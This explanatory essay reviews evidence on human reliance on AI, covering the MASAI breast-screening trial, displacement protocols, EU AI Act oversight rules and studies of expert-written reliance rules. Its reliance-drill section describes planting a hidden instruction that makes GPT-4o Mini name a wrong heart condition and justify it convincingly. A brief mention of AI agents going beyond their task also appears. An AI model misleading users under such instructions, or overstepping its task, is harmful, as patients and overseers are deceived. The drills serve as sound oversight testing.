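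Giving people a good AI system and letting them decide how to use it can achieve very little. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of how AI affects doctors' diagnoses, found only one randomised trial of open-ended diagnosis. Doctors with access to GPT-4, an OpenAI model now several generations old, scored 76%, and doctors without it scored 74%. The model alone scored 92%. This was a single trial with written cases, but the doctors with GPT-4 clearly missed most of the possible gain.

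Enforcing a rule in software doesn't guarantee that the rule is good either. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) found that letting people set their own standing rules for an AI agent did not protect them better when the agent went beyond its task.

### The MASAI mammography trial

The strongest evidence for a workflow rule comes from breast screening in Sweden, where two radiologists normally read every mammogram. Breast radiologists are in short supply, according to Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening*, and most mammograms show no cancer. The Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence (MASAI) trial tested whether software could decide which mammograms needed a second radiologist.

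The AI system gave each scan a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read the scans that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10. The system also marked suspicious findings on the images for the radiologists. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model*, a separate study that ran the same version of the software on past scans, suggests why this might work. In that study, 87.1% of the cancers that screening had found received a score of 10, so two radiologists would have read most of the scans with those cancers. The score was much less helpful for interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a screening that did not detect them, because only 45.0% of those scored 10.

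Between April 2021 and December 2022, the researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to AI-supported reading or to standard double reading, and later excluded 19 of them. Groups this large should have contained about the same number of cancers, so a clear difference in the results would be due to how the scans were read. They then followed the women for two years to count the interval cancers, which can include cancers that both the AI and the radiologist overlooked.

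*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, January 2026) gives the final results. The table combines them with the detection and workload figures from Sánchez and the number of interval cancers from Lund University.

| | AI-supported reading | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
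| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 (82 cancers) | 1.76 (93 cancers) |
| Sensitivity: share of cancers that screening found | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity: share of women without cancer whom screening cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| Reading workload | 44.2% lower | – |

If workload simply means the number of readings, a cut of 44% implies that about one scan in eight went to a second radiologist.

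The researchers designed the trial to show that the new protocol did not lead to a much higher rate of interval cancers, which they defined in advance as more than 20% higher. The rate was 12% lower under the new protocol, with a 95% confidence interval from 35% lower to 18% higher. The result narrowly met that standard, but the difference of 11 cancers could easily be chance (p = 0.41). Lund University's headline, "Fewer missed cancer cases", is correct about the count but overstates the statistical evidence.

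The evidence for the rise in detection is much stronger, though its value to patients is less certain. The sensitivity figures imply that screening found about 338 cancers with AI support and 262 without it. If all 76 extra cancers would otherwise have been diagnosed within two years, the AI group should have had about 76 fewer interval cancers, but it had only 11 fewer. The new protocol may have caught the others years early, which could save lives. Some may also have been cancers that would never have caused harm, and detecting these is called overdiagnosis. Lund University reports that the extra cancers were mostly small invasive ones that had not reached the lymph nodes. Sánchez points out that the trial did not measure overdiagnosis or deaths from breast cancer.

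### What the trial leaves open about reliance

MASAI tested a protocol that combined several changes to standard practice. In the AI group, most scans had fewer readers, and the AI marked any suspicious findings on all scans. The extra cancers detected might be due to the marks or to closer attention to scans that radiologists knew were high-risk, and the trial can't separate these effects. This matters little to a hospital that adopts the whole protocol, but a hospital that used only the marks or only the single reading would be relying on evidence from a different protocol.

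The trial also can't show whether any particular radiologist relied on the AI appropriately. The researchers randomised women and counted cancers, and radiologists with very different habits could produce the same count. Suppose two radiologists each read scans from 100 women with cancer, and the AI marks the cancer in 75 of them. The first radiologist accepts all 75 marks but finds only five of the other 25 cancers, perhaps because a scan without marks looks safe. The second wrongly dismisses eight marks but finds 13 of the unmarked cancers, so both find 80. The first probably needs to look harder at unmarked scans, and the second needs to take the marks more seriously, but a hospital that knew only their sensitivity couldn't tell which radiologist needed which advice.

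Smaller experiments that Sánchez reviews give some reason to worry about the first habit, because readers' accuracy fell sharply when the AI made a wrong suggestion or missed a cancer. These findings don't contradict the trial, since a protocol can improve screening overall even if its users handle the AI's mistakes badly.

The trial had no group in which the AI read scans alone, so it doesn't show how much the radiologists added either. According to AJMC, an American medical news outlet, Gommers said that at least one radiologist still read every scan, so the results did not support replacing health professionals with AI.

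Another protocol prevents this influence on the first reading. In ScreenTrustCAD, the study described in *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*, two radiologists read each scan without seeing the AI's result. If the AI's score was above a set level, the scan went to a consensus meeting even when neither radiologist had flagged it. This did better than conventional reading, but every scan still needed two radiologists, so a screening programme would give up the main saving in MASAI.

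### Letting a second person settle disagreements

Other protocols also hide the AI's answer from the people making the judgement. *Five Degrees of Separation* (Cabitza, Campagner and colleagues, 2025) compared five ways of combining human and AI judgements in four medical studies. The participants were 14 radiologists reading knee MRI scans, 44 medical professionals reading electrocardiograms (ECGs), 16 orthopaedists looking for spinal fractures on X-rays, and 256 specialists and trainees watching short endoscopy videos.

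In the arrangement called displacement, one person answers without seeing the AI's answer. If the person and the AI agree, that answer is final. If they disagree, a second person, who also doesn't see the AI's answer, decides the case. The software detects the disagreement but doesn't reveal it to anyone.

| Accuracy | MRI | ECG | X-ray | Endoscopy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person alone | 76% | 54% | 79% | 77% |
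| AI alone | 80% | 70% | 78% | 82% |
| Person sees the case and the AI's answer together | 84% | 82% | – | – |
| Person answers, then sees the AI's answer and can change theirs | 77% | 66% | 88% | 80% |
| A second person settles disagreements | 87% | 63% | 89% | 85% |

Displacement performed best in three of the four studies, although its lead on X-rays was not statistically significant. In both studies that compared the two, asking people to answer first produced worse results than showing them the AI's answer immediately. This raises doubts about guidance, such as the Canadian government's, that asks staff to form their own view before consulting an AI.

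For yes-or-no decisions, the reason displacement can work is simple. Call the people's accuracy h and the AI's a, and assume that they all make their errors independently. The final answer is right in three situations:

- The first person and the AI are both right: h × a.
- The first person is wrong, the AI is right, and the second person is right: (1 − h) × a × h.
- The first person is right, the AI is wrong, and the second person is right: h × (1 − a) × h.

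Adding these up and simplifying gives

**accuracy = h + h × (1 − h) × (2a − 1)**

The second part is the gain over one person working alone, which is positive whenever the AI is right more than half the time. The AI can therefore help people who are more accurate than it is. In an example from Cabitza and colleagues, an AI that is right 70% of the time would raise experts' accuracy from 85% to 90%.

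For the MRI study, the formula gives 0.76 + 0.76 × 0.24 × 0.6, or 87%, which matches the table. The remaining errors are the roughly eight in every 100 scans where the second person settles a disagreement wrongly, and the roughly five where the first person and the AI make the same mistake and nobody looks again. The arrangement requires fairly little extra reading, because the first radiologist and the AI agreed on 68% of the scans. A hospital would need about 132 readings per 100 scans, compared with 200 if two people read everything.

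According to the formula, when people are right 76% of the time, displacement beats the AI alone only if the AI's accuracy is below about 91%. Above that, the second person overturns too many correct answers. In the ECG study, people were right only 54% of the time, so even an AI that was right 70% of the time did better alone. A workflow that sends disagreements to a human therefore has to change as AI systems improve, unless the humans improve too.

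There are good reasons not to adopt displacement on this evidence. Nobody in the four studies worked that way. The researchers simulated it by drawing recorded answers at random and using a second recorded answer to settle each disagreement. They calculated the margin of error from the number of simulated draws, which they could increase at will, so a narrow margin doesn't make up for having only 14 radiologists. The assumption of independence is also doubtful, because some scans are hard for everyone. That may be why the formula predicted 89% for endoscopy but the simulation produced 85%.

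Cabitza and colleagues want organisations to use these calculations to choose a protocol before they introduce an AI system. Their prediction for people who see the AI's answer straight away assumes that those people will be at least as accurate as the AI alone. This assumption is risky, because people with plain AI advice scored slightly below the AI in the traffic-light experiment by Mozannar and colleagues. Cabitza and colleagues' more useful advice is to run a pilot study that records what people and the AI get right separately.

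They also recommend choosing, between two protocols of similar accuracy, the one less likely to erode people's skills, even if it is slightly less accurate. Any workflow that sends hard cases to a human needs that human to stay good at them. Sánchez describes a before-and-after study in which doctors' unassisted detection rate for adenomas, growths that can turn into bowel cancer, fell from 28.4% to 22.4% after they began using AI routinely. Other changes over the same period could explain part of the fall.

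### Testing staff with planted mistakes

An organisation can also periodically test whether its staff notice when the AI is wrong. *Monitoring Human Dependence On AI Systems With Reliance Drills* (Hunter, Moulange and colleagues, 2024) proposes an exercise in which someone secretly puts mistakes into the AI's output. Staff who accept the mistakes instead of reporting them may be relying on the AI too much. The exercise is modelled on phishing tests, in which a company sends its own employees fake scam emails.

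A drill has several steps:

- The organisation chooses mistakes that are serious enough to matter but not too obvious. A person can edit the AI's answers, or a hidden instruction can tell a language model to mislead the user. In one example, GPT-4o Mini normally identified the heart defect that causes a certain sound, but with such an instruction it named the wrong condition and explained its answer convincingly.
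- It weighs realism against risk. An unannounced drill during normal work shows how people really behave, but someone has to be able to stop it before a patient or customer comes to harm. Where that is impossible, as in the control of nuclear weapons, Hunter and colleagues would allow drills only in a separate training environment.
- After the drill, it checks that no planted mistake has slipped through, corrects any harm, and tells participants what happened.
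- It responds to failures, starting with a warning and moving on to training if they continue. If many people fail, it may have to redesign the work or remove the AI.

In a drill, unlike in ordinary work, the organisation knows exactly which answers are wrong, and it can plant as many as it needs.

The weaknesses of these drills are mostly about what a pass means. Someone who rejects everything the AI produces would pass every drill, so an organisation also has to count how often staff reject correct output. Hunter and colleagues recognise that drills might lead people to rely on AI too little. In one of their examples, a medical student has to report every planted mistake, so the result depends partly on how many are planted. A student who catches 90% of mistakes would fail a drill with ten of them about two times in three, while a student who catches only half would pass a drill with one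 mistake half the time. Planted mistakes may also differ from the system's own, so skill at spotting planted ones may not carry over.

Hunter and colleagues proposed the drills but did not test them, and their main application is a hypothetical one in which doctors use AI to draft emails to patients. They accept that organisations may want evidence before investing, and outline experiments that could provide it. The similarity to phishing tests doesn't show that drills reduce over-reliance, though it does make them look practical.

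### Laws that require human oversight

Governments can require organisations to build human checks into their work. The European Union's AI Act does this for "high-risk" systems and divides the duties between providers, who develop the systems, and deployers, who use them in their work.

Under *Article 14*, as published on artificialintelligenceact.eu, providers must design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. This oversight should aim to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. Providers must also enable the people overseeing a system to stay aware of automation bias. Deployers must follow the instructions for use and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Article 26 Obligations of Deployers of High-Risk AI Systems*.

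Most of this leaves the workflow to the organisation, but the Act is far more specific about systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical features. In general, nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it, although there are exceptions in policing, migration and border control. If each checker wrongly confirms one false match in ten, two independent checkers will both confirm only one in a hundred, but the rate stays at one in ten if the second simply signs what the first has signed.

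None of these duties for high-risk systems applies yet. The Act originally had all its rules in application by August 2027, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the high-risk ones, partly because the technical standards were late:

| Systems | Duties apply from |
|---|---|
| High-risk uses that the Act lists in Annex III, such as remote biometric identification | 2 December 2027 |
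| AI in products that other EU safety laws cover (Annex I), such as medical devices | 2 August 2028 |
| Older high-risk systems intended for public authorities | Authorities and providers must comply by 2 August 2030 |

Other high-risk systems already in use before the relevant date are exempt from the duties unless their design changes significantly after it. A hospital could therefore use an older diagnostic system for years without being subject to these rules. The same regulation weakened a broader duty on training. Organisations previously had to ensure that their staff knew enough about AI, and now have to take measures to help them develop that knowledge. The EU reasoned that a strict duty did not suit every organisation and particularly burdened small companies.

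The requirement to keep people aware of automation bias has also drawn criticism. *Automation bias in the AI Act* argues that the Act focuses on providers and does not adequately address design and context as causes of the bias. A provider can put a warning on the screen but cannot control how many cases an official must handle in a day. Awareness may also achieve little. Sánchez cites a trial in which wrong advice from a model misled even doctors who had received AI training.

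### Ben Green's objection

A more basic objection is that oversight laws give people a task they can't do. *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2022) surveyed 41 policy documents from around the world, including 23 laws and bills. Green uses "human oversight" to mean a person's judgement at the moment an algorithm produces a particular prediction or decision, as when a judge considers whether to follow a risk score and release a defendant before trial. For example, the EU restricts significant decisions based "solely" on automated processing, and Canada requires a human to make the final decision when a federal agency uses a high-risk system.

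According to Green, most research suggests that people can't reliably perform the oversight these policies require. Green argues that the policies can therefore do harm, because they make it acceptable to use an algorithm that would be unacceptable by itself. Suppose an algorithm gets 20 of every 100 benefit claims wrong, and an agency may use it only if an official reviews each decision. If the official corrects two errors and overturns one correct decision, 19 claims are still wrong. But the agency has satisfied the law, and it can blame the official who signed the decision when something goes wrong. Green also found that lawmakers rarely cited evidence that oversight worked. When policy documents did discuss the evidence, they usually expressed doubts.

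Green wrote before the EU adopted the AI Act, and supporters of the Act could reply that it requires more than the presence of a human overseer. The system's design must be suitable for oversight, and overseers must have the competence and authority to disagree with the system. These requirements answer Green's complaint about empty formalities, but a well-trained official with a good interface may still miss most of the errors. Only measurement can show whether oversight under the Act is effective.

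They could also point to MASAI, where people working with AI did better than people working without it. The trial undermines any claim that human and AI judgement can't be combined usefully. But it doesn't show that radiologists caught the AI's errors, which is the ability Green doubts. Much of the benefit could have come from the AI drawing attention to cancers that radiologists would have missed.

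A third reply is that human oversight has purposes besides catching errors. An official can listen to someone whose circumstances don't fit the algorithm's categories, and somebody has to answer for the decision. Green accepts that decisions involving ethics and individual context call for human judgement. If so, officials need the time and power to hear the person concerned, rather than just approve a list of scores. The argument about responsibility is weaker, because it too depends on officials being able to notice errors.

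Green proposes moving the main check on government algorithms from the individual official to the institution, rather than letting algorithms decide alone or never using them. Before adopting an algorithm, an agency would have to justify in writing why it suits the decision, and show evidence that the planned human oversight works and that the algorithm improves people's decisions. The agency could use the algorithm only after the public had been able to review the justification and evidence, and after it had obtained approval through a democratic process.

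MASAI comes close to the kind of evidence Green wants, because it tested the people, the software and the division of work together. But the first women entered the trial in April 2021 and the final results appeared in January 2026, which is a long time for an agency to wait. A reliance drill on a few dozen officials would be much faster and would directly test whether they notice the algorithm's mistakes, although it couldn't show whether the people affected by their decisions end up better off.

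## Whether experts can say where an AI system goes wrong

A professional body that writes its own rules for AI assumes that people who know the work can tell where a system is likely to fail. Researchers who learn rules from data are less sure. IntegrAI, for example, uses an algorithm to search for regions in the data instead of asking people to name them. The disagreement matters because following a rule about the wrong cases does harm.

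### The argument for doubt

The case against relying on experts has three premises:

1. A good reliance rule has to describe the system's error boundary, the line between the cases it gets right and those it gets wrong.
2. The position of that boundary depends on the system and its training data as well as on the subject.
3. Expertise in the subject gives no direct view of the system or its training data.

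If all three are true, knowing the subject isn't enough to write a good rule.

*Beyond Accuracy* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2019) defines an error boundary as a function that takes a case and the system's answer, and returns "true" if the answer is right and "false" if it is wrong. In the paper's example, a system that predicts hospital readmissions might be wrong about older patients with high blood pressure and younger patients with low blood pressure. A doctor who wrote a rule about diabetic patients would describe the wrong group, even if the rule sounded sensible. Still, a rule can be useful if it describes only part of the boundary, such as one group of patients for whom the system is reliably right.

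There is good evidence that where an AI goes wrong depends on the system. Stringham and colleagues found fewer error-prone groups of problems for GPT-4o than for GPT-3.5 on the same school mathematics problems. A mathematics teacher could not have predicted this difference from knowing mathematics. Cabrera and colleagues point out that even the people who build a system have to test it to find out what it has learned.

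The premise about expertise is more open to question. Bansal and colleagues note that a doctor may know things missing from a patient's electronic record, such as whether the patient takes their medication. A doctor who knew that the system only used the record could write a plausible rule against relying on its predictions for patients who have stopped taking their medication, without any data on the system's errors. The supplier would only have to tell the doctor what information the system uses. But this kind of knowledge doesn't help with errors a system can make even when it has all the relevant information.

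### Cases that are hard for people

Experts also know which cases are hard for people. If the same cases were hard for AI, a radiologist who knows that faint bleeds are hard to see could write a rule warning that the system may miss them, and would probably be right.

Recent comparisons of people and language models have produced conflicting results. *Humanity's First Exam* (2026) compared human raters with 18 models on 19 kinds of task and found a correlation of −0.64 between human and model accuracy, so models tended to do better on the kinds of task where people did worse. People were least accurate on logical deduction, which the models almost always got right. Counting objects and reading text in images were among the easiest tasks for people and the hardest for the models. The test used only prompts that at least three of four raters could solve, so it is better evidence about easy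 tasks than about specialist work.

On more specialised questions, people's judgements of difficulty were a better guide to where models go wrong. *SciPredict* (2026) tested whether models could predict the results of scientific experiments. The models were more accurate on experiments that human experts rated as easier and more feasible to predict, but the models' own confidence was a poor guide to their accuracy. In *Are LLM Assistants Regulatory Ready?* (2026), eight systems answered questions about the EU's AI Act. They tended to make more mistakes on questions the annotator considered difficult, though the correlation was only moderate. Even where difficulty is a reasonable guide, there are exceptions. In one example from *Do LLMs and Humans Find the Same Questions Difficult?* (2025), 67% of people correctly answered a Japanese quiz question with "lantern", but the model answered "torch".

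An expert who correctly predicts where an AI makes errors may still write a bad rule. In *The Shared Word* (2026), a study of Dutch word puzzles, models were generally more accurate on puzzles that more people had solved. But GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, solved 72.5% of the 43 puzzles on which all three human judgements were wrong. People who followed the rule "trust yourself when the puzzle is hard" would have rejected most of those correct answers.

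The most valuable rules would cover tasks that are easy for people but hard for the AI, such as counting objects, because experts can't predict those failures from how hard a task seems to them.

### Skills that are hard to put into words

Older research gives another reason to doubt that experts can write such rules. In the 1970s, AI researchers were building expert systems, programs that reproduced a specialist's reasoning from written knowledge, often in the form of rules. *The Art of Artificial Intelligence* (Feigenbaum, 1977) listed acquiring this knowledge from specialists among the important problems in designing these systems.

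Eliciting expertise from experts proved slow. D'Agapeyeff, of the company Expertech, reported that AI researchers widely regarded it as "extremely onerous". But D'Agapeyeff thought it could be fairly simple, rather difficult or virtually impossible, depending on the expert and the expertise.

A reliance rule is easier to write than an expert system in that it needs only a description of a group of cases and an instruction, not a whole method of diagnosis. But it is also harder, because a doctor who has just started using an AI system has no skill at spotting its mistakes comparable to the diagnostic skill that specialists had when they struggled to explain their reasoning.

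The doctor also has to know where their own judgement is better than the system's. Experienced doctors may recognise an odd case on sight without being able to say what is odd about it. They might then overrule the AI at the right moments but be unable to write a rule that would help a junior colleague do the same.

### Which error boundaries people can learn

Experts might still learn a system's error boundary by working with it. Bansal and colleagues tested which boundaries people can learn this way, using a game in which online workers decided whether objects on an imaginary assembly line were defective, with advice from an AI called Marvin. If they accepted the advice, they earned 4 cents when it was right and lost 16 cents when it was wrong. They could also press a button to get the correct answer, which earned nothing. Accepting the advice therefore earned more on average than pressing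 the button only if Marvin was right more than 80% of the time.

The researchers decided at random which objects were defective, so workers couldn't learn to judge the objects themselves, only to recognize when Marvin was wrong. In one game, Marvin made mistakes on small circles. One worker first learned to reject its advice on small red circles, then lost money on small blue ones and learned to reject it on those too. After another mistake on a small red circle, the worker finally treated all small circles alike. Most of this worker's errors came before round 45.

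Workers earned more when one description, such as "red squares", covered all the errors than when it took two, such as "red squares and small circles". They generally earned less when the objects had more visible features, which gave them more possible patterns to consider.

Bansal and colleagues also varied how cleanly the description separated Marvin's right answers from its wrong ones. The third column of the table follows from the payoffs:

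| Marvin's error rate on objects that fit the description | Error rate on other objects | Average gain from accepting advice on other objects | Workers' choices over time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | 4 cents | Improved |
| 85% | 0% | 4 cents | Improved |
| 70% | 0% | 4 cents | Improved, but many hesitated to trust Marvin |
| 85% | 15% | 1 cent | Barely improved, with about half choosing well |

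Workers struggled most when errors occurred both inside and outside the region. This may be partly because trusting Marvin on the other objects earned them only a cent on average. The results may also overstate how well workers did, because the researchers excluded the lowest-scoring quarter to remove people who weren't trying.

Real systems mostly resemble the last row. In the earlier example with 100 cases, the AI also makes some errors outside the region. The boundary may look even messier to an expert if the system uses information that the expert can't see. The workers also found out after every decision whether they had been right, while a radiologist may wait months for a later scan to show this, or never find out. Experts therefore can't rely on experience alone to learn a realistic error boundary. With a record of the system's answers and the correct ones, they could count the errors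 instead of remembering them.

### Lessons in people's own words

Mozannar, Satyanarayan and Sontag (2021), in *Teaching Humans When To Defer to a Classifier via Exemplars*, had people write the descriptions themselves. Participants answered questions about short passages based on Wikipedia articles. They could give their own answer to each question or let an AI answer it, without seeing the AI's answer first. The simulated AI was always right on some of 11 topics, such as politics or soccer, and always wrong on the others.

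Participants worked through nine practice questions. After each one, they saw the right answer, the AI's answer, two related examples and ten words typical of that group of questions. They then wrote a lesson about when to use the AI. Their lessons stayed on the screen during a test of 15 questions, seven of which the AI got right.

Of the 50 participants, 25 wrote accurate lessons, such as "The AI is not good at answering questions about plants." Another 14 wrote lessons that were too broad, too narrow, or about the type of question instead of its topic. The remaining 11 wrote something irrelevant. Another group of 50 practised with a standard explanation method, without the related examples or typical words, and only 14 of them wrote accurate lessons.

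The table shows people's scores on the test. Each score measures, from 0 to 100, how much the words of an answer overlap with those of the correct one. The AI alone would have scored 46.7.

| | All questions | Questions left to the AI | Questions people answered themselves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrote accurate lessons | 62.8 | 53.4 | 73.9 |
| Wrote inaccurate lessons | 53.5 | 50.0 | 60.6 |
| No lessons, but saw the AI's answers | 57.6 | 57.8 | 57.6 |

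People with accurate lessons scored nine points higher overall than people with inaccurate ones, a statistically significant difference, but the lessons may not have caused much of it. The AI was always right or always wrong on a given topic, so anyone who applied accurate lessons perfectly would have scored close to 100 on the questions they left to the AI. People with accurate lessons scored 53.4 on those questions, not far above the 46.7 they could have expected from choosing them at random. Most of their lead came from questions they answered themselves, perhaps because people who write good lessons are also more careful readers.

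Even so, the share of accurate lessons is informative because the conditions were favourable. Half of the participants failed to describe the pattern in the AI's errors, even though the errors always lined up with ordinary topics and an algorithm had selected practice questions to reveal them.

Mozannar and colleagues had first examined one of the best real systems for these questions. They found only a few small regions of error, which would have left even a perfect rule writer with little to write about. They therefore simulated an AI whose errors would be easier to describe.

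### Preferring rules that make sense

Experts might also resist an accurate description because it doesn't fit how they think about the subject. Chen, Bai and colleagues (2026) observed something similar in *Editable XAI*, when they let people rewrite an AI's explanations. These were short decision rules that predicted a person's income, the price of a house or whether someone had heart disease.

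In a first study, 14 university students created and edited such rules. They could refer to a ready-made rule, and an on-screen indicator showed how accurate their own version was. The ready-made rules were more accurate, but most participants preferred rules that reflected their own reasoning. One said, "the more I focused on accuracy, like, the less I used logic". Participants were less sure about numbers, and one wanted to know the normal resting blood pressure. A cardiologist would know that, but couldn't look up in a textbook the blood pressure above which a particular AI system becomes unreliable.

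A second study, with 43 students, measured how editing changed the AI. The researchers split the data into two parts with different patterns. They trained the AI on one part and gave participants background knowledge from the other. Some participants could only read the AI's rules, some could edit them, and some could edit them with suggestions from software.

| | AI's accuracy on the data it had trained on | AI's accuracy on the data behind the participants' knowledge |
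|---|---|---|
| Read only | 78.9% | 49.5% |
| Edited by hand | 59.8% | 71.4% |
| Edited with suggestions | 69.9% | 75.7% |

Participants who edited the AI by hand wrote what they had learned into the rules. Their edits made the AI much less accurate on cases that didn't match this knowledge. On cases that did match, the edits seemed to make it more accurate, but that effect varied between tasks and wasn't statistically significant overall.

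These rules explained the AI's predictions, and editing the rules changed the predictions, but none of them told a user when to rely on the AI. The study therefore gives only indirect evidence about reliance rules, and its participants were students, not experts. But a preference for rules that make sense could be a bigger problem for reliance rules than for these. A sensible account of heart disease has a fair chance of being true because doctors have studied its causes. An AI's errors may come from an accident of its training data, so an accurate description of them may make no medical sense.

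### Rules for when to trust a classifier

*Human-AI Collaboration via Conditional Delegation* (Lai, Carton and colleagues, 2022) provides the best evidence that people can write such rules. In conditional delegation, people decide in advance which kinds of case an AI may handle, and software applies their rules. The researchers tested this on content moderation, where volunteers have too many comments to read them all.

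The AI was a classifier that labelled comments as toxic or not toxic. Each human-written rule was a single keyword, and the system reported a comment if it contained the keyword and the classifier labelled it toxic. Moderators on the discussion site Reddit already write simpler rules, which report every comment that contains a given word. These rules often report harmless comments, because people also swear when they are being friendly.

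The researchers recruited 240 crowdworkers and excluded six who failed a simple test of recognising toxic comments. Half worked with Wikipedia comments, similar to the 70,000 used to train the classifier. The other half used the same classifier on Reddit comments, where it was much less accurate. The Reddit comments introduced distribution shift, a difference between the data a system was trained on and the data it is used on.

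Participants could search for a word and read the comments that contained it. A quarter wrote plain keyword rules without any AI. The others saw the classifier's verdict on each comment. Some also saw the words behind each verdict, and some of that group also saw a list of the 15 words that most often drove the verdicts. Nobody saw the correct labels, so participants had to judge for themselves whether the classifier was right. Each had to write at least ten rules and earned a bonus that rose with every toxic comment reported and fell with every harmless one reported.

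The main measure was precision, the share of reported comments that really were toxic. For one keyword:

**precision = toxic comments reported ÷ all comments reported**

Without the AI, a comment counts as reported if it contains the keyword. With the AI, the classifier must also call the comment toxic. Lai and colleagues combined each person's rules in two ways. Average precision is the mean over the person's keywords, so a rare word counts as much as a common one. Union precision pools all the comments that the person's keywords report. Suppose one word reports 10 comments, nine of them toxic, a second word reports 990, of which 594 are toxic, and no comment contains both. Average precision is (90% + 60%) ÷ 2 = 75%, but union precision is 603 ÷ 1,000, or about 60%, because the second word reports 99% of the comments.

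| People's keywords combined with the classifier, compared with... | Wikipedia | Reddit |
|---|---|---|
| The classifier alone | More precise on both measures | More precise on both measures |
| Keyword rules written without AI | More precise on both measures | No better on either measure; worse on union precision for people who saw the list of key words |

On Wikipedia, people and the classifier together did better than either did alone. The classifier made it possible to use words that would be useless as ordinary keywords. For example, "you" appears in many harmless comments, but the classifier was good at detecting when it was part of a personal attack, so "you" became one of the most productive rules.

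On Reddit, the keywords still improved on the classifier, but people could choose equally good ones without its help. One problem was a common swear word, which was a reliable sign of toxicity on Wikipedia but a weaker one on Reddit, where people also use it in harmless comments. More than half of the Reddit participants who saw the classifier's verdicts used the word as a rule, but it was not among the ten most popular choices of those who worked without AI.

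The list of key words included this word, and people who saw the list wrote rules faster and copied more of their rules from it. But the list showed which words influenced the classifier, not where it was right. On Reddit, the union precision of people who saw the list was lower than that of people without AI (p = 0.004) and of people who saw only the classifier's verdicts (p = 0.028). Participants were about as confident in their rules on Reddit as on Wikipedia, so they couldn't tell from their confidence that anything was wrong.

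This result is the strongest reply to the argument for doubt. The participants weren't experts in moderation and knew nothing about the training data, yet in about ten minutes they found regions where the classifier was more trustworthy than usual. They could do this because they had a search box and a few thousand real cases in which to check the classifier's answers. The argument for doubt only shows that experts can't tell where a system becomes unreliable from the information they normally have. The participants also had an easier task than describing every kind of error, since they only had to find some regions where the classifier was safe to trust.

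One reason not to read too much into the result is that precision doesn't count the toxic comments that a person's rules miss. A rule-writer can raise precision by targeting only a few extreme insults, so higher precision than the classifier's doesn't mean better moderation overall. Lai and colleagues accept this because volunteer moderators can't deal with every toxic comment, but a hospital could not ignore the bleeds that its rules missed.

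The other is that participants could recognise most of the classifier's errors just by reading the comments, since any fluent reader of English has some expertise in recognising insults. But a radiologist checking a scan that an AI has cleared may miss the same bleed the AI missed. When experts can't recognise an error on sight, they need the right answer to compare with the AI's.

### What rule writers need to see

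Taken together, these studies suggest that experts should write reliance rules with the system's results in front of them. Those results should include:

- The system's answers on cases from the writers' own workplace. The Reddit results show how badly a rule can transfer from one setting to another.
- The right answers, from a source that the AI's advice hasn't influenced.
- People's unaided answers to the same cases.
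- The results of each draft rule on cases that the writers haven't seen.

Experts are good at explaining patterns, including ones that arise by chance. Suppose an AI is wrong on 10% of cases entirely at random, so no type of case is more error-prone than another. An expert looks at ten separate groups of 20 cases, such as older patients or scans from a particular machine. Each group has about a 13% chance of containing four or more errors, at least twice the normal rate, and there is about a 76% chance that at least one group will. The expert will therefore probably find a suspicious group, and may well think of a plausible reason for it. Testing the AI on new cases from that group would usually expose the mistake.

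Experts can still suggest which groups to check, recognise which errors are dangerous and point out information the system lacks. They also know what to ask about a system. Mozannar and colleagues describe earlier research in which 21 pathologists listed what they wanted to know about an AI system before working with it.

Hardly any studies have domain experts write reliance rules and then test whether the rules are right. Mozannar and colleagues wrote in 2021 that experts would have to develop such guidelines but that no standard method existed. Most of the rule writers in the studies above were crowdworkers or students. Such tests from 2025 and 2026 are just as hard to find.

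In the closest recent work, *You Shall Not Pass!*, Choudhuri, Bird and colleagues (2026) studied how much autonomy 448 professional developers at Microsoft would accept from AI in different parts of their work. Acceptance was lowest for design work, work with other people and tasks central to the developers' professional identity. Developers were also less willing to let AI act on their behalf in tasks they were accountable for, but more willing to let it make decisions in demanding ones. They may have good reasons for these limits, but limits based on identity or accountability don't describe where the AI makes mistakes. Because the study was about preferences, it can't show whether the developers could describe those mistakes.

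A direct test would be fairly simple. Researchers could ask one group of radiologists to write rules from experience alone, and another to write them after seeing a system's results on a few hundred scans. They could then score both sets of rules on new scans, using the right answers and radiologists' unaided readings. They could get p, h and a in the formula for each rule's gain from these records, and compare the two sets before asking anyone to follow them.

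## Whether people follow written advice about when to rely on AI

Even a correct rule for using an AI system can fail to change what people do. A radiologist may never read the rule, or may read it and forget it. They may remember it but not realise that it applies to the scan on the screen, or they may realise this and still decide not to follow it.

The compliance rate c in the formula for a rule's gain depends on all of these. Suppose 90% of users remember a rule, recognise 70% of the cases it covers, and follow it in 80% of those cases. Then c is 0.9 × 0.7 × 0.8, or about one half. In the earlier example with 100 cases, the rule would add three correct decisions instead of six.

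Users can also apply a rule to cases it doesn't cover, which the formula doesn't account for. In the example, the AI is right on 65 of the 70 cases outside the region, and the person alone is right on 49. Each time someone mistakenly rejects the AI's answer there, they lose 0.23 of a correct decision on average, while applying the rule to a case inside the region gains them only 0.2. Someone who applied the rule to 20 cases inside the region and 20 outside it would get about 79 right, compared with 80 if they had always accepted the AI's answer.

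### Remembering the rule

Most experiments on AI advice can't show how much of the guidance people forget, because participants get it during the task or minutes before. Cabrera and colleagues, for instance, put their descriptions of AI behaviour beside the difficult cases. A hospital can't expect staff to give the same attention to a policy document they read in their first week.

Medicine has more experience with written advice. Doctors have received guidelines for decades, and researchers have measured how much their care changes as a result. In *Effectiveness and efficiency of guideline dissemination and implementation strategies* (2004), Jeremy Grimshaw and colleagues reviewed 235 studies. In trials that randomised groups of doctors, such as whole practices, distributing educational materials improved compliance with recommended care by a median of 8.1 percentage points, reminders by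 14.1, and audit and feedback, which gives doctors a summary of their own performance, by 7.0. The figure for educational materials comes from only four comparisons, so the ranking is uncertain, but none of these methods brought doctors close to full compliance.

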